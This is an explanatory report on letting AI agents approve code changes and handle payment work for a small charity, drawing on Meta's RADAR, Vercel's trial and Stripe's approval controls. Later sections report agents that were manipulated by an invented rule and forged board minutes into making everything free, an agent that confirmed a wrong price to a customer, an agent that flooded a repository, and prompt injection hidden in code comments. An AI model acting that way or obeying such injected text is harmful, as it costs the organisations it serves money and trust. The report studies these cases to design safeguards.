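The simplest method is to list the sensitive files. On GitHub, a developer writes the list in a file called CODEOWNERS. Each line gives a pattern, such as a folder name, and the owners of the matching files. If the repository also requires code owner approval, nobody can merge a change to those files until an owner approves it. The charity could name its developer as the owner of the folders for the ticket shop, the donation form and the database.

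These rules can fail without anyone noticing. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that the last matching line takes precedence, so a broad line near the bottom can replace the owner named in a stricter line above it. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax. If a line names someone who doesn't exist or lacks write access, GitHub assigns no owner. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, for the same reason the agent shouldn't be able to change its own instruction file.

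Even a correct list is crude. Meta used to freeze code changes at busy times such as Black Friday, and for a while experts chose which paths to freeze. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the list reflected the experts' perception of risk and that they had to keep updating it by hand. The list also blocked harmless changes, such as edits to comments, which are notes for programmers that the computer ignores.

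For the charity, the opposite error, treating a risky change as safe, matters more. The folder that holds its date library probably isn't listed as sensitive, but if the ticket shop uses that library to decide when sales close, a bad update could stop sales early.

### Size limits

Some companies automatically approve only small changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* says the company's AI reviewer won't approve large ones, because small changes are easier to review, test and roll back. These are sensible reasons, but they concern how easily people can check and undo a change, not how much harm it can do.

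The size of a code change can be a poor guide to its risk. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, compares two pull requests from Rewind, a company that backs up other businesses' data. One is a twelve-line migration (a change to a database's structure) that adds an index to a table with 50 million rows. Building the index can lock the table and take the whole service down. The other has 3,000 lines, but a tool regenerated all of them from an updated description of how two programs communicate, and North considers it almost free of risk. A size limit would let the migration through and send the regenerated code to a senior engineer.

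Cloudflare uses the size of a change to decide how many AI agents review it. In the simplified rules it has published, a change of up to 10 lines gets two agents, one of up to 100 lines gets four, and a larger one gets seven or more. Any file whose path sounds related to security triggers the full review. North's migration would get only four agents unless its path triggered the full review. Cloudflare hides generated files from its reviewers but still shows them migrations, because tools often mark migrations as generated even though somebody has to check them.

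North goes too far, however, in saying that risk has almost nothing to do with line count. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, studied 2,980 code changes at Amazon's Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. They trained models on different kinds of information about each change:

| What the model used | Share of risky changes it found | Share of its alarms that were right |
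|---|---|---|
| Size of the change only | 61% | 54% |
| Structure of the code only, such as how many branches and nested steps it has | 78% | 85% |
| Everything, including style errors and type of change | 79% | 93% |

Only 5% of the changes were risky, so a model that flagged changes at random would have been right in 5% of its alarms. Size is therefore a real but weak signal. It also adds nothing to the other signals, since the full model did just as well when Kurup and colleagues removed the size measures.

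A size limit still makes sense for keeping changes small enough to check. Rewind's AI reviewers don't take on changes of more than about 10,000 lines, because no person or model can usefully keep track of that much at once. Rewind keeps this limit separate from its risk grade.

### A trained risk score

A risk score ranks code changes by how likely they are to cause harm. Meta's is called the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a pull request). An early version used roughly a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched, how many changes its author had made before, and whether the same file had caused an incident. This version could not analyze the code itself, so it might flag a change that only added a comment if the file had caused an incident before.

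Abreu and colleagues predict a code change's risk from its title, test plan and code. They took a language model already trained on Meta's code and trained it further on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused a severe incident and 0 if it had not. The risk score of a new change is the probability the model assigns to the label 1. Meta can then hold back whatever share of changes it chooses, starting with the riskiest. Meta (2025) credits the score with helping to end its major code freezes.

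The researchers tested the score on 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused severe incidents. Holding back the riskiest 10% would have caught 42.3% of the incidents, about four times as many as holding back a random 10%. But incidents are so rare that only about 1 in 140 of the changes held back would have caused one. Holding back the riskiest half would have caught 88.5% of the incidents and missed about 35.

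An engineer whose change is blocked also needs to know what to check, which a risk score doesn't show. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried highlighting the parts of a change that the model had weighted most. The top two blocks covered the lines behind an outage 54% of the time, and engineers had to read about a quarter of the changed lines. That is better than reading a random quarter, but an engineer who checked only the highlighted code would miss the cause nearly half the time.

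The charity cannot train a score like this because it may have had only three changes that caused incidents, while Meta's training data included 1,981. Using a score trained at a larger company might work, but neither study tested that. Meta's model did about as well in a second part of Meta, and Kurup and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their two collections of code.

### A language model that reads the change

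A general language model needs no incident history, so the charity could use one straight away. It can also find problems that depend on what the code does. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes one at Customer.io, which makes customer messaging software. A developer wrote a job to find inactive users. The job needed only each user's ID, activity count and last visit, but the developer reused an existing object that also contained names and email addresses. The code then sent the whole object to an outside service that stored every request. The tests passed, but the AI reviewer traced the data across files and flagged the leak. A path rule or size limit could easily have missed it.

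Intercom's AI reviewer similarly found the fault in the misleading one-line text change. The new wording contradicted a check elsewhere in the code, and engineers thought the reviewer was wrong until they looked into it.

Such examples don't show how much a reviewer misses. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known defects in open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best reviewer found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team judging it by its comments would have thought it much safer than it was. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what gets merged. In another test, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers found about 40% of the issues.

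These results probably understate how well a model could review changes today. The strongest model Pereira and colleagues tested as a reviewer was GPT-5.2, which newer models have surpassed. The test was also hard, because every defect in it had already got past the project's checks. But a sorting system needs to catch this kind of defect, since it decides which changes no person will read.

A model can also grade the risk of a change without finding a specific defect. Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change, some background and six worked examples. It found 78% of the risky changes, about as many as the model they had trained. However, only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky, compared with 93% for the trained model. At that rate it would flag about a quarter of all changes, which might make it useless to a company with thousands of changes a week. The charity might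 have two changes a week, so an unnecessary review every fortnight would be a small burden. The bigger problem is that both models missed about a fifth of the risky changes.

Some risks don't appear in the change itself. Cloudflare says its reviewers can see that a change alters how one system communicates with others, but can't confirm that somebody has updated those other systems. They also struggle with faults that depend on the order of two events.

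### How Rewind combines the methods

Rewind has more than a dozen AI reviewers, and each looks for one kind of problem, such as a dangerous migration, a security hole or a change that would be hard to undo. They report what they find, how serious it is and how confident they are. An ordinary program with fixed rules then turns the findings into a grade of low, medium or high risk. If a reviewer finds that a migration would lock a table, the program grades the change high-risk, even if the change is only twelve lines long.

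A separate policy file lists the paths that always need human review, including those for logins, secrets, encryption and the rules on who may approve changes. The AI reviewers cannot overrule it. Rewind had a model propose the list for each repository, and people reviewed every proposal, removing some entries and adding others. Having a model draft the list saves work, but someone still has to keep it up to date. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a simpler combination of one model and two fixed rules. The model labels 92% of security changes high-risk, leaving the rest to the other safeguards.

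In its first two weeks, Rewind's system approved about 40% of pull requests, and nobody linked a revert or an incident to any of them. When a person also reviewed a change the system had approved, they agreed with the approval about 99% of the time. North calls these figures directional, and there are good reasons to be cautious. In the first week the system's approvals had no effect, so people were reviewing everything. The reviewers could see the system's verdict, which may have influenced theirs. And many of the approved changes were one-line updates to Rewind's own libraries, which it had already tested.

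Rewind also requires a person to merge any code change that an agent wrote, even after the AI reviewer approves it.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta has gone further with RADAR, a system that merges some agent-written changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company wanted it. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. The average change also doubled in size. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

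RADAR combines path rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer, and it applies them differently depending on who or what wrote the change. It expresses the risk score as a percentile. P20, for example, means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores qualify. These are the usual settings, though each part of Meta can choose its own:

| Source of the change | Risk score needed | AI review of each change | Clean 60-day record | Daily cap |
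|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same edit everywhere | None | No | No | No |
| A script that uses a language model | P20 | Yes | No | No |
| An agent following saved instructions | P50 if the instructions are on an approved list, otherwise P20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person | P5 | Yes | No | No |

People face the strictest threshold. Adams and colleagues explain this only by saying that changes by people and by bots differ in risk and volume. One likely reason is that an agent with saved instructions repeats the same narrow job, so its record is a good guide to its next change. A person's next change is harder to predict, since the same person might fix a spelling mistake and then rewrite the login system.

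If a person's change passes, RADAR's first step is to let the author release it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR skips that review only if the change also meets stricter criteria.

### One change, stage by stage

Suppose Meta's coding agent, RACER, deletes a function that no other code uses. It is following a runbook, a set of saved instructions for one kind of job, in this case removing dead code. RACER writes the change in an isolated environment, runs its checks there and submits the result. RADAR then takes it through seven stages:

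1. **Source.** RADAR identifies the change as the work of a bot and finds the runbook behind it.
2. **Record.** Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents. It also needs few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes for those rates to mean something. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.
3. **Daily cap.** Each runbook has a limit, from 10 changes a day up to 2,000 for those with a long safe record. If the instructions turn out to have a fault, the cap limits how far it can spread in a day.
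4. **Excluded code.** The change must not touch code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting. RADAR also excludes open-source code and anything that needs extra reviews. If the unused function were part of the accounting system, a person would have to review its deletion, however small.
5. **Risk score.** This runbook is on the approved list, so the change needs a score in the safest half. With a runbook that wasn't on the list, it would have to be in the safest fifth.
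6. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. Removing dead code, correcting comments and adding tests count as safe. A bug, a security hole or a large structural change counts as risky, and a single one is enough to disqualify the change. The model must also rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
7. **Delay.** RADAR waits before merging, and a person can still reject the change during that time. Meta can adjust the length of the wait.

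If the change fails a check, it goes to a human reviewer.

The confidence rule is probably the weakest of these checks. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right when it rates its confidence at 8. A runbook's track record is stronger evidence because it is based on what happened to earlier changes. Even if two runbooks produce identical code, RADAR will block the one with a history of reverts.

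Changes made by fixed scripts skip both the risk score and the AI review, since Meta approves the script itself once. One part of the company relies on the AI reviewer and has set its risk threshold for bots so loosely that the score has almost no effect.

### What do RADAR's results show?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, with up to 25,000 reviews a day. Compared with other changes, the ones it reviewed were reverted one third as often and led to production incidents one fiftieth as often. These results show that a company can run such a system at very large scale without an obvious disaster, but not that automatic review is safer than human review.

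RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should fail less often whoever reviews them. Meta tested the risk score before RADAR existed, and the riskier half of the changes had about 270 incidents while the safer half had about 35, a rate roughly one eighth as high. RADAR can't have caused that gap. It also favours simple jobs such as removing dead code and excludes sensitive systems, which should widen the gap further. How much of the one-fiftieth figure comes from selection is unknown, but it could be nearly all of it.

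To find out, Meta could send human reviewers a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to merge. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at Meta of more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Assigning an extra reviewer and warning authors who tried to merge without approval led to more discussion and raised the share of changes that ended up below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, with almost no extra review time. The trial measured risk scores, though, and lower scores don't necessarily mean fewer incidents.

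A footnote in the RADAR paper may be better evidence than the rates. It seems to report that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, skipping human review did no harm in those cases. But the experts judged with hindsight, and the paper doesn't describe how they decided or how many incidents there were. One fiftieth of Meta's 2023 incident rate would mean about 18 incidents.

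Adams and colleagues also divided reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge, so the rates for merged changes alone could be higher. If every problem came from the merged changes and the comparison rates stayed the same, the revert rate would still be only about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. Counting reverts can also miss faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and fewer people read these changes.

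Meta also loosened RADAR's risk threshold from P25 to P50, and afterwards the system approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say this increased approvals without making the system less safe. They don't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. Their revert and incident figures cover the whole period, so the average could hide a rise in incidents after Meta loosened the threshold.

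The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible as worded because a 100% cut would bring the time down to zero. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. The paper also reports a 35% cut in the median time that changes spend in review, which is mathematically possible.

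### What can a small organisation copy?

The charity can use several of RADAR's checks without any training data. It can exclude the ticket shop, the donation form and every migration by path, add the date library to the list, and limit the agent to a few merges a day. A delay before merging is also easy to add, but it helps only if somebody looks at the change in that time. If the developer works on Tuesdays and Thursdays, a 24-hour wait that starts on a Friday will end before they are back at work.

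The 60-day record is harder to copy. If the agent makes 20 repairs in that time and all of them work, the estimated chance that the next one fails is still 1 in 22 under Laplace's rule of succession.

The charity can test its sorting rules before relying on them. Rewind ran a simulated version of its reviewers on about 3,000 old pull requests before building the system. The charity's developer could likewise run the rules on the last 50 changes to the site and check every one labelled low-risk. This would expose a badly wrong rule, such as a misspelt folder name, in an afternoon, but it would be much less likely to expose a rare error. If the rules mislabel one change in 100, a sample of 50 will contain no mistakes about 60% of the time.

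## Do small changes fail more often when no person reviews them?

In the trials that companies have published, small low-risk changes did not fail noticeably more often without a human reviewer. But these trials were small and did not randomly assign changes to review, so they could have missed a modest increase in failures. They also provide almost no information about rare, expensive failures.

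### Vercel's trial

The most detailed results come from a trial at Vercel, a web hosting company, which published them in April 2026. The trial covered one large repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Engineers open more than 400 pull requests a week there, and a person used to have to approve every one. Pull requests waited an average of 29 hours from "ready for review" to merge, yet reviewers had approved over half of them without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

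Vercel now has a language model read each pull request's title, description and code and give it one of two labels:

| Label | Kinds of change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| HIGH | Logins, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | A person |
| LOW | Appearance, tests, documentation, tidying of code, features that are still switched off | The agent, though the author can still ask a colleague for a review |

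The model must quote lines from the change before choosing a label, so that the label is based on the code and not just the title. Each assessment costs about five cents. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always HIGH, and a change to any file under a code owner rule always needs a person's approval.

The company introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled every pull request, but its labels did not affect who had to approve the change. Staff spent about three weeks of this phase improving the model's instructions. In the second, the model posted its label and reasons on each pull request, where engineers could report mistakes. In the third, the agent started approving LOW changes itself.

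Vercel decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate passed 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if it had to roll the live site back to an earlier version more than 7.2 times a week, or if the team turned against the system. Setting these conditions early makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The revert limit was loose, though. Low-risk changes that people reviewed had a revert rate of only 0.39%, so the rate for unreviewed ones could have been 13 times as high without passing the limit. Vercel also compared its results with a stricter threshold of 1%.

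Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that the agent approved without human review, and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and none traced back to a change the agent had approved.

Only one rollback involved an incident. The rolled-back change had altered the site's redirects, which send visitors from one address to another. The model had labelled the change HIGH, but a person reviewed and approved it.

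Reviewers had more time for risky changes because their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about 5. They raised a security concern on 27.2% of HIGH changes, up from 6.3%. But the share they approved with almost no review barely changed, going from 12.4% to 11.9%.

### Was the comparison fair?

Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes a control group and concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. However, reviews of low-risk changes were voluntary, and engineers are more likely to ask for one when they feel unsure about a change. The reviewed group therefore probably contained harder changes, which could have led to more reverts even if the reviews were useful.

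Many of the reviews may also have been superficial, since 70% produced no comments. If so, the trial partly compared no review with cursory review.

Open-source projects seem to make similar choices. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with only 25% of their bug fixes. This suggests that people skip review where they expect little risk.

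Chance could also explain why both reverts were in the reviewed group. If review had no effect and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 low-risk changes, both would land in that group about 19% of the time (513/1,184 × 512/1,183). The result is therefore weak evidence that unreviewed changes were safer, and two reverts are too few to show that the two rates were equal.

As with RADAR, random assignment would settle the question, but Vercel would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reverts from 0.4% to 0.8% (by the standard formula for comparing two rates). At 400 pull requests a week, collecting them would take more than six months even if every pull request were low-risk.

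### What can 671 clean changes rule out?

Suppose each unreviewed change independently has the same probability p of being reverted. The chance of no reverts in 671 changes is then (1 − p)^671. If p were 1%, that chance would be about 1 in 850, so a rate that high is very unlikely. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be about 1 in 2, so the result is consistent with that rate.

The upper bound is the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well. Vercel calculated it with a standard method called the Wilson interval. When there are no failures in n changes, the 95% upper bound is:

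**3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)**

The number 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For 671 changes, the formula gives 3.84 ÷ 674.84, or 0.57%, which Vercel rounds to 0.6%. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 175.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives a similar answer. The failure rate p that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n changes is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 671 changes this is 0.45%, slightly lower than Vercel's figure because the rule allows a larger chance that the true rate is above the limit.

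Under the same rule, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 changes without a failure, since 3 ÷ 30,000 = 1/10,000. If one change failed, it would take about 47,000. Vercel's agent merges about 230 pull requests a week, 58% of the repository's total, so it would take two and a half years to reach 30,000. The charity makes two code changes a week and would take almost 300 years.

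For the repair to the phone menu, a bound of 0.6% is low enough to skip review. Even if 0.6% of such repairs went wrong, a $15 review that catches half the faults would pay for itself only if a fault cost more than $5,000. A broken menu on a small charity's site is unlikely to cost that much. But the charity can't assume Vercel's number applies to its own repairs, because a company with a large engineering team probably has much better automatic tests than one part-time developer can write.

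### What have other companies found?

Three other software companies have described similar systems, with less evidence about safety:

| Company | Changes approved without a human reviewer | Reported failures | Upper bound by the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.45% |
| Intercom, pilot | Just over 100 | No reverts | About 3% |
| Customer.io (Bates) | Just over 500 | No production incidents | About 0.6% |
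| Ona | Not published | Not published | None |

At Intercom, AI now approves about 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. The company started with the safest work, such as small bug fixes and the removal of old on-off settings, according to *2×*, a post by its technology chief on the blog of Fin, Intercom's AI product. Of the changes the AI approves, 86% are 20 lines or shorter. The pilot's clean record is encouraging, but its sample of 100 is too small to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 2%.

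Intercom also tests its AI reviewer on past pull requests with known faults whenever it changes the reviewer's code or instructions, as Fin's *Webinar Q&A* explains. This is a good way to measure how many faults a reviewer catches.

Customer.io's AI approves more than 60% of all pull requests. Bates reports no production incidents over three months, but gives no figures for comparable changes that people approved. Companies usually reserve the word "incident" for more serious problems, so a change could need reverting without counting as one.

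Ona, which sells tools for coding agents, introduced automatic approval in March 2026. In Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, the company lists six conditions for a low-risk change. It must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not touch:

- the definitions of the messages that programs exchange
- database migrations
- infrastructure or the automatic build and test settings
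- logins and access rights
- audit logs or monitoring

These conditions don't cover payments or personal data, so a 900-line rewrite of the charity's donation form would qualify as low-risk if it didn't change anything on the list.

A person at Ona still has to merge every change, and the company's auditors can trace that step. That person is often the change's author, who used to wait almost three hours for a first approval and now waits about four minutes. Merging makes somebody responsible for the release, but it doesn't mean a second person has reviewed the code. Stark reports that the number of merged pull requests tripled in four weeks but gives no revert or incident rates, so the results show only that the process became faster.

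All four companies sell AI products or services, and a company whose trial went badly has less reason to publish the results. Four good reports are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if every company that ran such a trial had to report its results.

### Who wrote the code, and who approved it?

Another comparison from Intercom looks much stronger. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. For code that runs in the customer's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom uses these figures to argue that its automatic approval is at least as strict as human approval.

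The figures compare changes by who wrote them, though, not by who approved them. Agents write about 93% of Intercom's pull requests, which by Fin's definition means that an engineer describes the problem and the agent writes all the code. Only 19% of pull requests go through without a human reviewer, so people must still approve about four in five of the agent-written ones. The low revert rate for AI-written code therefore applies mostly to code that people approved.

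Intercom has not published a comparison of similar agent-written changes with and without a human reviewer. It would need such a comparison to measure the effect of approval.

The figures also don't prove that agents write better code than people. Human-written changes are now less than 7% of the total, and they may include a large share of difficult or urgent work. Adams and colleagues face the same problem with RADAR at Meta, because the changes it reviews are safer to begin with.

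It can also be hard to tell which code an agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 saved changes by Claude Code in public repositories, but a search for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. The rest carried other traces, such as a line in the description. A company that checks only for the agent's account could count a lot of AI-written code as human-written.

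Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over 11 months while the number of releases doubled. Automatic approval was running for only the last few weeks of that period, so it can't explain most of the improvement.

### What do revert rates miss?

Even a fault that somebody notices may not show up in the revert rate, because developers often write a new fix instead of undoing the change that caused it. *ReDef* (2025) found that reverts made up only about 13% of the commits related to fixing faults in 22 projects. If Vercel's repository had a similar ratio, two reverts would correspond to about a dozen other faults that engineers fixed without reverting.

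Some faults can survive for a long time because nothing visibly breaks. For example, the misleading one-line text change at Intercom contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. The AI reviewer found it while working through old pull requests, so it had probably passed human review. The change was short enough for any size limit and would not crash anything. If no customer complained, it could have stayed in the product for years and been counted as a success.

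Other faults become visible long after the change that introduced them. Intercom (2026) described an outage on 21 April in which its customer service agent stopped answering some conversations for about 8% of customers. A new release had triggered a database fault that had been in the code for several years, although the change responsible did not modify any database code. An automatic rollback restored service within 12 minutes, but the change looked unrelated, so it went out again that evening and caused a second, longer failure. Engineers then repaired the old fault. If failures were measured by counting reverts, the original mistake would have counted as a success for all those years, and the new change might have counted as the failure instead. Intercom has not said who wrote or approved either change.

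An agent can also do damage that revert rates do not measure. Fin describes a confused agent that pushed hundreds of thousands of changes to Intercom's main repository. Engineers could not use the repository until GitHub's staff repaired it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 196,212 pull requests at another, unnamed company, has the same weakness. As AI wrote more of the code, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The revert rate did not rise. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

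When a team makes more changes, failures can increase even if the failure rate stays the same. Engineers at Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, roughly doubled the number of changes they merged on busy days. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026, roughly in line with the number of changes. If an agent lets the charity make four times as many changes at the same failure rate, the charity's developer will have four times as many failures to fix.

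### What does this mean for money and data?

Vercel's model labels 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH. It wrongly labels about 7% low-risk, and the agent can approve those unless a code owner rule covers the files. Vercel gives no equivalent figure for payment changes.

Suppose the charity makes 20 changes a year to the code that handles its supporter data. At the same rate, an average of 1.4 of them a year would be wrongly labelled low-risk, with a 77% chance of at least one. Most of these would do no harm, because most changes work. But the 671 clean changes are weak evidence about how often such mislabelled changes fail, since they were mainly things like styling and documentation. Even if 20 of them were mislabelled data changes, that would only show that the failure rate for that kind of change was probably below 14%.

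Letting the model decide which changes need review would also save the charity very little. Reviewing all 20 changes costs $300 a year at $15 each, and skipping review of the 1.4 changes the model wrongly labels low-risk would save $21. A leak of the supporter list could cost $200,000. The charity should therefore put every file that handles payments or personal data under a code owner rule, so that a person reviews each change regardless of the model's label.

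The model can still catch risks in files that nobody thought to list, such as Customer.io's background job that would have sent names and email addresses to an outside service. Vercel's model labels a change LOW if it finds no evidence of risk. The charity should reverse this default for code that might reach supporter data, so that the model labels a change HIGH unless it can explain why the change is safe.

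Fixed rules also protect against people who try to deceive the model, for example by hiding instructions in a code comment. Vercel removes invisible characters from what the model reads, gives the model no tools and never lets the agent approve changes from first-time contributors. Vercel seems too optimistic in saying that a successful attack could at most get one low-risk change approved, because an attacker would want the model to label a dangerous change LOW. If the change touched fewer than 100 files, only the code owner rule could still send it to a person.

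A low revert rate is least reassuring for code that handles payments or personal data, because reverting the code does not undo what it has already done. If a faulty change makes the charity's site refund every donation twice, the developer can revert it in a minute and stop further refunds, but the charity would still have to ask each donor to return the extra money.

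## Which payment and refund work can an agent do?

"Payments" covers four different jobs at the charity. Staff look up transactions, change the code that takes payments, change settings such as prices and bank details, and move money. Mistakes in these jobs do different kinds of damage:

| Work | Example | What can go wrong | What the charity can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transactions | Check whether a donor paid twice | The agent sends donors' details to an outsider | Nothing, once somebody has a copy |
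| Changing payment code | Repair the ticket shop's discount | Every buyer pays the wrong amount | The code at once, the charges one buyer at a time |
| Changing settings | Change a ticket price, or the bank account that receives the income | Tickets sell too cheaply, or the income goes to a stranger | The setting at once, but rarely the sales or transfers |
| Moving money | Refund a duplicate donation | The agent refunds the wrong donor or the wrong amount | A refund for a short time at most, a transfer only in some cases |

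### Reading transactions

An agent can look up payments without being able to change them if its credential is narrow enough. Programs log in to a payment provider with an API key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that anyone with an ordinary secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. With a restricted key, the owner chooses None, Read or Write for each kind of record, and every setting starts at None. If the charity's agent has Read for payments and None for everything else, it can find the duplicate donation but can't refund it, even if someone tells it to.

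Write access on Stripe includes Read access, so an agent that can change a kind of record can also see it. The agent needs its own key, because the website's key must be able to take payments.

An agent that only answers questions can still mislead people about money. In 2026 the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap sent a customer an email with a typo that made a small price rise look like a doubling. When the customer asked about it, the company's agent confirmed the wrong price (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). The charity's agent should therefore check the payment record rather than rely on an email.

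### Changing payment code

Airwallex, a payments company, has a person review every code change. "We make no exceptions, even for code by AI agents," its engineering director, Andy Chow, said in *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality* (McClure, 2026). Airwallex's agents had contributed more than 11,000 merged changes since late 2025, including over 3,700 in March 2026.

At 15 minutes per change, March's reviews would have taken 925 hours, or about six people working full time. The real figure may be lower because the changes averaged 40 lines. Airwallex's example shows that a payments company can keep human review at this volume. It doesn't show how many faults the reviewers catch, because Airwallex tracks how often changes fail but doesn't give the rate.

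A review can also miss a payment fault because the change doesn't look like payment code. WooCommerce, which makes shop software for WordPress, runs its own live store on each weekday's unfinished version of that software. An AI reviewer reads the changes, an agent tries out the shop on a test copy, and a person decides whether to merge. In the second week, one update replaced an index that helped the database find records quickly. The software's core didn't need the old index, but add-ons for payments and subscriptions did. Searches for subscription renewals slowed to an average of 34 seconds each.

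The update passed both AI checks, and the person who merged it approved it too. An engineer noticed the problem a few hours later on a chart of slow database searches and restored a suitable index the same day. For payment code, the charity therefore needs somebody to review the change and somebody to watch the first sales after its release.

The agent can still do most of the work. Stripe offers a sandbox, a test environment that has separate keys and moves no real money. With a sandbox key, the agent can repair the discount, make test ticket purchases and refund them. The developer then reviews the repair and releases it.

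### Changing prices and bank details

A limit on refunds doesn't prevent losses if the agent can change prices. In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test an agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom. According to the paper's account, republished by To Vima, one journalist cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and the agent set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation and gave it away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

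Anthropic then supplied a stronger model and a second agent to act as its chief executive. A reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Newer models may be harder to fool, but if the agent can't edit the price field, prices are protected even when it believes a forgery.

Bank details are more dangerous to change than prices, because one change can redirect all the charity's later income. Stripe lets owners require approval for new or changed bank accounts, and the charity should add that rule because the default rules may not cover them. According to Stripe's *API keys*, an owner can tag a restricted key as belonging to an agent, and Stripe then applies default approval rules that cover "account configuration changes". But the list in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*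 contains only refunds, cancelled subscriptions, payouts, currency conversions and two kinds of outgoing payment.

Such a rule works like a list of approved payees. The agent can prepare a transfer to an account that a person has already approved, but it can't add accounts to the list by itself. This prevents payments to strangers but not duplicate payments to the right supplier.

### How far can a payment be undone?

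Refunds are safer than other ways of moving money because the agent can't choose where the money goes. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a refund can go only to the original payment method, and that refunds on a payment can't total more than the buyer paid. A fraudster who tricks the agent can get a refund for a ticket and still use it, but can't collect someone else's donation.

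Mistakes are still easy to make. Suppose a donor accidentally gives $50 twice and the agent refunds one gift. The refund can take 5 to 10 business days to appear, so the donor writes again after a week, and the agent refunds the other gift too. Stripe's rules allow both refunds, but the charity has lost a donation the donor meant to make. With bank debits, a donor can also receive the same money twice if the charity issues a refund while the donor's bank is disputing the payment.

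Staff can cancel some card refunds for a short time after they're issued, but only by hand in Stripe's dashboard. After that, the charity has to ask the donor to send the money back. Stripe also keeps its processing fee from the original payment.

Transfers to a bank account are harder to recover. Stripe allows payout reversals only for connected accounts (such as those of marketplace sellers) with banks in the US or Canada, according to *Reverse a payout*. Even then, the bank can later refuse the reversal, as Stripe's *Payout reversals* explains. PayPal cannot reverse a payment sent to the wrong email address, although the sender can cancel it if nobody has claimed it.

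A holding period gives people time to catch these errors before the money leaves. According to Stripe's *Manage payouts*, owners can cancel a manual payout while it's pending, and Stripe sometimes holds payouts for its own review. The charity can't count on Stripe to hold the right ones. It could instead collect the agent's refunds during the day, send staff the list at noon and release the refunds at four o'clock.

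### The agent prepares, a person releases

In a prepare-and-release arrangement, the agent does all the work up to the payment, and a person then authorizes it. Schlacht's *Approving agent-initiated transfers* describes how this works at Sequence, a service that automates transfers. The agent sets up the transfer, Sequence pauses it and returns an approval link, and no money leaves until a person approves.

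On Stripe, the charity's duplicate donation would go through these steps:

1. The agent finds the two payments and asks Stripe to refund one of them.
2. Stripe recognises the agent's key, blocks the refund and creates an approval request.
3. The agent can add a reason, such as "donor paid twice".
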